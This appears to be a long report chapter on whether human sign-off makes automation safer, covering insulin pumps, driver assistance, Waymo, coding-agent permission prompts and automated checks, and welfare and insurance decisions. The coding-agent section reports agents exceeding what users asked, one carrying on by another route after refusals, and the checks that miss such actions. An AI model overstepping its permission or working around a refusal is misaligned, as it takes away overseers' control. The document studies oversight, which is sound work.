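Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) tested the simplest form of automatic action in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. They randomly assigned 247 patients to two groups for three months. All of them used an insulin pump and a glucose sensor, but one group's pumps also stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours if blood sugar fell below a set level and the patient did not respond. That group had an average of 1.5 episodes of low blood sugar at night per week, compared with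 2.2 in the other group. Four patients had a severe episode, all in the group whose pumps did not stop automatically. Average blood sugar was similar in both groups, so there was no sign that the pauses left patients short of insulin.

Newer pumps raise the dose as well as lower it. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues gave 112 patients such a pump and 56 a pump and sensor that left the dosing to them. Patients' time in the target blood sugar range rose from 61% to 71% of the day with the automatic pump and stayed at 59% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time with low blood sugar also fell slightly. No one in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but one patient with an automatic pump developed ketoacidosis,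 a dangerous complication of too little insulin.

These trials are better evidence than crash records, because participants were randomly assigned to the automatic version and both groups had the same information about their blood sugar. But the trials were short, and they measured blood sugar more than lasting damage to health. Users of the newer pump also still have to tell it what they are about to eat. However, the pump can adjust the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Nobody could approve each of those changes, so requiring approval would in practice have meant making far fewer of them.

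### Cars that steer while the driver answers for them

Automatic brakes and insulin pumps work in the background. Partial driving automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, is supervised automation. It steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead for miles at a time while the driver watches the road.

This arrangement is about liability as well as technology. The industry classifies a driving system mainly by who must respond to hazards, and the maker decides that when it designs the system. A carmaker could sell the same steering software as an aid to a responsible driver or, if it were willing to answer for the result, as a replacement for one. Keeping the driver responsible lets the carmaker sell a system that can't handle every hazard and share the blame for a crash with the driver, as Tesla did after the one in Key Largo. For self-driving cars, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act instead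 makes a company answerable for how they drive.

PARTS compared three levels of lane assistance. A warning alone reduced run-off-road crashes by 2%, which was not statistically significant. Lane keeping, which steers the car back when it drifts, reduced them by 5%. With lane centring as well, which steers continuously, the reduction was 4%. The margins of error overlap, so the data don't establish that lane keeping was better than a warning, and they show no sign that continuous steering added any benefit.

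Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for an added benefit from partial automation on motorways, where it was most likely to appear. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes there than Rogues with only warnings and automatic braking. But the difference was 43% on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would rarely have been using the system, so something else probably explains much of the gap. People who bought partial automation may drive differently. The Rogues with partial automation also had fewer lane-departure crashes, mainly in the dark, which suggests that some of them had better headlights. In BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to lane-departure crashes.

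Cicchino concludes that there is "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes. This doesn't show that it fails to prevent them, because she had data on few crashes and knew only which cars had the system, not whether it was on. In one study of General Motors' Super Cruise, it was never used in 28% of the cars that had it. The Nissans and BMWs she studied also had early versions of partial automation. Even a very good system would have had a limited effect, because only 6% of US police-reported crashes are of a type it might prevent and happen on the roads where people mostly use it.

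If partial automation does prevent some crashes, inattention may offset part of that benefit. Cicchino cites studies in which drivers using it looked away from the road more often and for longer, and did more things unrelated to driving. Carmakers try to counter this with reminders to pay attention. In a study the IIHS published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. They received 3,858 reminders, roughly one every three miles, and typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel. As they learned the timing, they let fewer reminders escalate to a stronger warning, but they also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away from the road, taking their hands off the wheel, or doing something else.

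Fourteen people in one model of car is a small sample, but the pattern fits McGee's 23 strikeouts. Drivers learned from the reminders how to satisfy the car's test of attention, which isn't the same as watching the road. A company that measured supervision by how quickly drivers answered its reminders would have concluded that their supervision was improving.

### Cars with nobody to supervise them

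Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has removed the supervising driver. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without one. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. They had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. There were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, presumably because other drivers can still hit a car that is being driven safely.

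The data come from Waymo itself, though US law requires it to report crashes and it publishes enough for others to repeat the calculation. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and cars of every age. An analysis with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars.

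Waymo's cars are probably much safer than ordinary driving where they operate, and they clearly don't need a person in the driving seat to achieve that. But the record doesn't show that removing the supervisor made them safe, or that a Tesla or a Nissan would become safer without one. Waymo's cars carry more sensors than most private cars, and one company owns and maintains them and decides where they go. So far they haven't operated in cities with much snow. Staff can also respond remotely when a car requests help with something unusual. A clean test would run the same car on the same roads with and without a supervisor.

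Waymo's own early testing comes closest to that, and it favours the supervisor. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) examined 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained test driver at the wheel. When a test driver took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise. It found 47 cases in which the car touched, or would have touched, another vehicle, a person or an object. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred only in simulation because the driver had intervened.

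If the simulations are right, the test drivers prevented 62% of the 47 contacts. Most of the 47 were minor, and the simulations rely on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. Still, this is a real benefit of human supervision, and the 62% figure probably understates how well the drivers did, because no supervisor could have prevented some of the 18 contacts that happened. Unlike car owners, test drivers are trained and watch the road as their job. Even so, an Uber test driver failed to prevent a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

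The drivers were also supervising a less capable car than Waymo runs now. Waymo's current cars have had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so a supervisor who prevented every one would avert one per 90 million miles. If she caused one serious crash over that distance by taking over when she shouldn't have, she would cancel the benefit. Human drivers in the same areas have about 19 serious crashes every 90 million miles, so she would have to intervene very rarely, and almost always correctly, to make the car safer. The test drivers probably made the 2019 cars safer. They might well make today's cars less safe, although nobody has tested this.

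## Does approving each step make software agents safer?

Approving each step probably makes coding agents only slightly safer, because people approve nearly everything. In one experiment, 1,053 testers stopped about one in seven plainly dangerous commands, while an automated check stopped about eight in nine. However, the company behind the experiment also sells the agent, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

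### How a coding agent asks for permission

A coding agent is an AI that writes software by reading and editing files and running commands, often dozens for one request. If a developer asks why a web page loads slowly, the agent might search the code, install a measuring tool, start a server, change three files and run the tests.

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, paused by default before running a command or changing a file. The developer saw the proposed action and could allow it, refuse it, or allow it and stop being asked about similar commands. This applied the bank's proposal arrangement to every step of a job.

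Approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. Most of the actions developers are asked to approve are harmless, and a dangerous one can look much like the rest. A command that empties a temporary folder may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes the whole project.

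Many developers therefore switch off some of the prompts, so they approve fewer steps than the default setting requires. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off entirely.

### The 1,053-tester experiment

Anthropic built auto mode to find out whether an automated check could replace the prompts. A separate AI model reviews risky kinds of action before the agent takes them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might be persuasive but wrong. If the model blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the ordinary prompts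 return.

For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

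The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the check allowed. The other numbers in this table follow from these.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
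| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the automated check alone. People caught 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise, which makes people a less reliable backup for the automated check.

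By the earlier calculation, a 16% rise in dangerous proposals would cancel the benefit of a 13.6% catch rate. A developer could cause such a rise by giving the agent riskier work or wider access because she expects to see each step before it happens.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving requests quickly from the start. Still, one would expect people to refuse less often after approving 50 harmless requests.

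The published results of this experiment include catch rates but not false overrides. Anthropic had earlier tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Such a mistake usually matters little, because the agent can try another way.

### Would developers do better on their own projects?

The testers may have been careless because they had nothing to lose. Deleting a database in a test environment harms no one, and real developers say they take this into account. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often subtler.

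Developers also know things about their own projects that testers don't. Suppose a developer asks an agent to "clean up" and it proposes deleting an old copy of the code. Whether this is a mistake depends on what she meant and whether a colleague still needs the copy. The automated check has trouble with such cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so people do catch mistakes of this kind.

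That article describes the check as arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The comparison with careful reviewers is fair, but the later experiment suggests there may not be many such reviewers.

People did much better in a small independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The figure would be about 68% without the most harmless one, a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

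Differences between the two experiments could explain much of the gap. Yan described each action in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and participants should have refused more than a third of the actions. A developer, by contrast, may see one dangerous command among hundreds. Yan's result suggests that people can judge an agent's actions reasonably well when the descriptions are clear and the prompts are few, although participants still approved about two in five of the actions they should have refused.

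In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. These misses matter most if the agent can do something irreversible. The experiment did not measure how often dangerous commands occur or how much harm each could cause.

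### What happens in real use

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. Most of the prompts are harmless, so high approval rates don't prove that people are careless. But developers' answers in a survey by Salerno and colleagues suggest that many don't look closely: 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

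Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for careless approvals, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code.

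Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

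Anthropic also looked for actual harm by having an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm included actions like deleting records from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

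This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 3,000 of every 100,000 automatic ones, there would be 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 automatic ones per 100,000, so auto mode would be slightly worse.

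Using a model as the grader could also bias the comparison. The automated check tends to err by classifying actions as authorized when the user gave no permission. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will also classify as authorized some of the harmful actions that the check let through, and auto mode will look safer than it is. Still, manual approval did not prevent serious harm in a noticeable share of the flagged sessions, although the people approving the actions had their own work at stake.

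### Approving plans instead of steps

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of the individual actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, in which the agent sets out everything it intends to do before it starts. The user can edit the plan, approve it or send it back, and can still interrupt the agent later.

Plans are easier to judge than strings of commands because there are few of them, they are in ordinary language, and they concern what the developer wants, which she knows well. The 39% figure shows that people still pay some attention to their agents. But it is little help in estimating how many dangerous plans they would catch, since a developer who rejects a plan may simply prefer another design.

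A plan might also include "tidy up the test data" without specifying the folder the agent will delete. According to a later paper that cites *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026), developers in that study sometimes treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Approving plans therefore seems a good way to keep an agent on the right task, but it can't replace checking individual commands.

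Refusing a single step may not stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents let people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

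### From approving to watching

Experienced users approve fewer steps and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

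Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. In this report's terms, they have switched from a non-agentic AI to supervised automation. The company advises governments not to require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice, but the advice fits the results of the later experiment.

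The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are supervising well. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing a dangerous action wasn't among the five main reasons Anthropic listed.

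Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom made up for it with other safeguards. These developers also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received. So people who move from approving to watching may just be supervising less.

Watching an agent can still work if someone can undo the damage. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, and half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a developer can often spot a bad edit and reverse it. Of the actions that Anthropic's models took in other companies' products, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Only a check beforehand can help with those actions, because interrupting the agent afterward is too late.

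### Replace the reviewer or redesign the review?

If people review agents' actions poorly, developers could automate the checking, as Anthropic has done, or design agents that people can supervise properly. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue for better design in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They say today's agents are almost impossible to supervise because users must judge a rapid stream of commands, plans and explanations while doing their own work, and because users' attention and skills decline as they rely more on the agent.

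The paper also describes a feedback loop as a potential risk, but does not measure it. Companies may use approvals to train their agents, so if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could produce agents that sound more confident and show less of what reviewers need to see.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose six groups of remedies:

- Friction at important moments: the developer records her own view before seeing the agent's, or has to say what her approval assumes.
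- Better choice of decisions: the agent asks only when it needs human judgment, and groups related changes so that she can review them together. Automated checks handle whatever needs no judgment.
- Monitoring of the reviewer: her employer tracks whether she spends less time on each review while approving as much as before, and plants known errors to see if she catches them.
- Training: she regularly programs without AI, and learns to notice when her attention is slipping.
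- Workload: she takes breaks, rotates between tasks and shares long reviews with colleagues.
- Role design: the reviewer has the right expertise, doesn't benefit from approving, and has no output target that penalises careful checking.

They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may game whatever the employer measures. The role changes would also be expensive, because most developers now supervise the agents that do their work, so a separate reviewer would mean paying a second person.

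Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the work is under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The surveys support this reply to some extent, since many developers report becoming less careful with experience.

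Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that these would help, but tired people don't read them, and a wrong explanation can mislead. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information, but 58% wanted a permanent record of what the agent had done. Such a record could help a developer investigate damage afterwards, even if she never reads it in real time.

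The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with people's wishes that nobody will need to supervise them. The reply is that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' approvals won't produce those advances if users aren't paying attention.

None of these replies addresses the possibility that another machine may be better than people at spotting dangerous commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would use automated checks only where no judgment is needed, yet Anthropic's check judges each command and caught far more than people did. But the experiment compared it with ordinary prompts, not with the kind of review they propose, so it can't show that a redesigned human check would fail too.

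Asking for approval less often may not be enough by itself. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than people who had to review all 18, though neither group had much time to get tired with so few actions. Giving people something concrete to check may help more. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who compared old and new code line by line were less likely to approve four of the survey's seven types of action without checking them, including destructive commands and access to passwords.

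Coding companies are already moving to automated checks. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Cursor has made a similar check the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that only about 7% of Cursor chats using this check interrupt the user.

A human reviewer can still help by catching what the automated check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, a reviewer who caught half of the check's 116 misses would have raised the combined catch rate from 89% to about 94.5%. Reviewers are probably more likely to manage this for a few important decisions than for hundreds of routine ones. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers rely on.

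In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, but developers may not review those changes carefully. Those who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

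## What has human sign-off achieved in welfare, insurance and war?

Human sign-off has clearly changed outcomes in at least one real system, a child-welfare hotline where staff had their own evidence to weigh against the machine's score. In other systems, reviewers have spent seconds on each case or applied the same faulty rule as the machine, so their approval changed little except who was recorded as making the decision.

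### Forty-one policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) collects 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none of these seven defines the term.

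Green first finds that little evidence supports these policies. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect, even when they are free to disagree with the machine. London police trusted a live facial recognition system so much that they judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whose scores favored release. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

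His second finding is that human oversight can legitimise faulty systems. Officials who would otherwise distrust an algorithm adopt it because a person will check it, and that person takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

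Green also criticises a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences. It then has to be good enough to justify those changes, and the judge's discretion doesn't make it any better.

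The first finding fits the experiments on automation bias, although Green acknowledges an exception in child welfare. The second rests on examples. Green didn't measure whether governments adopt worse algorithms when the rules require human oversight, which would be hard to do. Individual systems offer a more direct test, because it is sometimes possible to find out what the reviewers saw, how long they had, whether they could refuse, and what happened to the cases they approved.

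### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. The state later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases.

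The investigators may have stopped many false accusations, but we can't tell from the two percentages how many. Suppose that 85 of every 100 cases were wrong before anyone looked at them, and that the investigators kept all 15 correct ones. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, they must have kept about 12 wrong cases and dropped the other 73, catching 86% of the errors. Doctors in the dermatology study caught 34% of an AI's errors, so it is more likely that the investigators received stronger cases to begin with. According to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the computer could find fraud by default if a claimant didn't answer its questionnaire within ten days. The automatic findings would therefore have included many people who had not seen the questionnaire.

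By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the fraud cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). For example, if a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost her job, her wages would average $500 a week over the 13 weeks, so she would appear to have been working during the seven weeks when she claimed benefits.

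An investigator who accepted averaging would confirm the accusation however carefully she read the file. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Without the averaging cases, the agency would have reversed only about 13% of the findings it had reviewed by then. So most of the errors that remained despite human involvement came from a rule that both the staff and the computer applied, and sign-off is a poor remedy for such errors. Contacting the claimant was a better remedy, and in another 15% of the reversals the agency had done so and learned something new.

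A person whose fraud finding was reversed may still have owed money. The agency maintains that most of those it cleared had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The distinction mattered to them because fraud carried heavy penalties. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and describes a $20 million settlement that came almost nine years later. In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone.

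### Australia takes the people out

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale, after removing staff who could have prevented it. Officials had long compared the income people reported to the welfare agency with what employers reported to the tax office. When the figures disagreed, staff would normally ask the person, and if necessary the employer, what she had earned each fortnight. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, the agency largely stopped making these enquiries and instead asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy, often years later. If she didn't reply or had lost her payslips, the computer spread her annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

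By late 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 of these notices a week, roughly as many as its staff had previously handled in a year. The government conceded in 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

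The old process protected people mainly because staff collected evidence that the computer didn't have, and less because they approved the final figure. It also limited the damage, since the agency could pursue only as many people as its staff could investigate. If Australia had kept an officer just to click "approve" on each averaged debt, this would probably have slowed the process a little without preventing the mistakes.

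### Call screeners who knew better than the score

Staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They decide which calls to send for investigation, and since August 2016 a computer has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, they need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

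A software fault then gave the model some wrong inputs, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one it should have produced. This created a natural experiment on whether people notice a model's mistakes on the job. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff often did. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff sent almost 60% to investigation when the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the other calls. The investigations supported their judgment, as more than half of the underestimated cases that staff sent on led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

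Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of the calls that the screen marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57% of those marked by mistake. Having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged staff from dropping some calls, although a wrongly marked call could still deserve investigation for reasons that weren't part of the model.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. The staff heard the call themselves and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even where the model's input data were wrong. They had time to look, and they had done the job without a score before 2016. Staff hired later might not do as well. The screen also showed only the score, not the inputs. Showing the inputs might have revealed the fault, but it might equally have persuaded staff not to check the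 records.

The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model should have shown, which isn't the same as the child's true risk, and most of the differences were small. But the staff were making real decisions about children, and they corrected many of the model's errors, apparently without knowing that it had a fault. Michigan's process also included human investigators, at least in name, but the hotline staff had a second source of facts as well.

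### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica took these figures from internal Cigna documents. A system called PxDx checked each test or procedure against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, a Cigna doctor signed the refusal as part of a batch, without opening the patient's file, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor described signing 50 in ten seconds.

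One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose physician had ordered a $350 blood test for a suspected vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, claiming that the test was not "medically necessary". The doctor who signed the refusal letter had rejected about 60,000 claims in a month. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal because van Terheyden had no previous record of the deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled both doctors seven months after the test.

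Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It describes PxDx as a way to pay for routine screenings faster, and says the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't keep anyone from getting care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

If the former employees are right, the doctors could have refused to sign but lacked the information to know when they should. Their signatures still mattered, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about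 $135 per refusal, which is less than a proper review would have cost. The legal requirement for a doctor's review had protected patients by making refusals expensive, and batch sign-off removed that expense while appearing to satisfy the requirement.

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of their case proceed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had interpreted its plans as allowing an algorithm to make the decision as long as a medical director "pushes the button". Courthouse News reports that Drozd concluded this reading conflicts with the plans' plain language. He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the patients hadn't identified the terms that entitled them to payment. He was deciding only whether the case could continue,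 so no court has yet established how Cigna's doctors worked. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, proposes a schedule under which lawyers would still be filing motions in May 2027.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth is about whether doctors or a computer program decided when to end patients' care. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that the US government funds for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and their families are suing, claiming that the company used the program to cut off care even though its plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide.

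UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process with safeguards. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator is unsure, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's information individually and doesn't rely on the nH Predict program. Coordinators do use the program to help plan a patient's discharge and to decide when to review whether she still needs to stay.

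This division of powers is sensible because it requires the most qualified person to make the decision most likely to hurt the patient. But nH Predict could still influence denials without any physician seeing its prediction. If it predicts a stay of 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17, the prediction has helped determine when someone will question the patient's care. Managers also set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, according to an investigation by the news site STAT summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, so staff may have had reason to follow the predictions. A physician who decides each case independently can't easily correct for this influence, because she sees only the cases that coordinators send her.

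The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but there are other explanations. When the company tested one model, reviews became faster and denials increased, but according to the minutes of an internal meeting, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The subcommittee's staff warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations.

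More recent figures suggest that the physicians' review was unreliable. A government inspector's analysis of requests from June 2024 found that UnitedHealthcare had reversed 99.7% of the denials of admission to nursing facilities that patients or their providers appealed, according to a July 2026 letter to the insurer from two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). People probably appeal the denials they have the best chance of overturning, and an appeal may include new documents, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly all denials were wrong. But if the first review had been careful, more denials should have survived appeal. UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. If so, people made these poor decisions without it, while working for a company that saves money by denying admission.

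The lawsuit is still far from a verdict. In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, but not the tool's source code. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients' lawyers until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and says the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

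### Laws that require a clinician

Several US states have responded by writing the clinician's role into law. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and requires AI tools to consider the patient's own medical history. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Arizona's House Bill 2175 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

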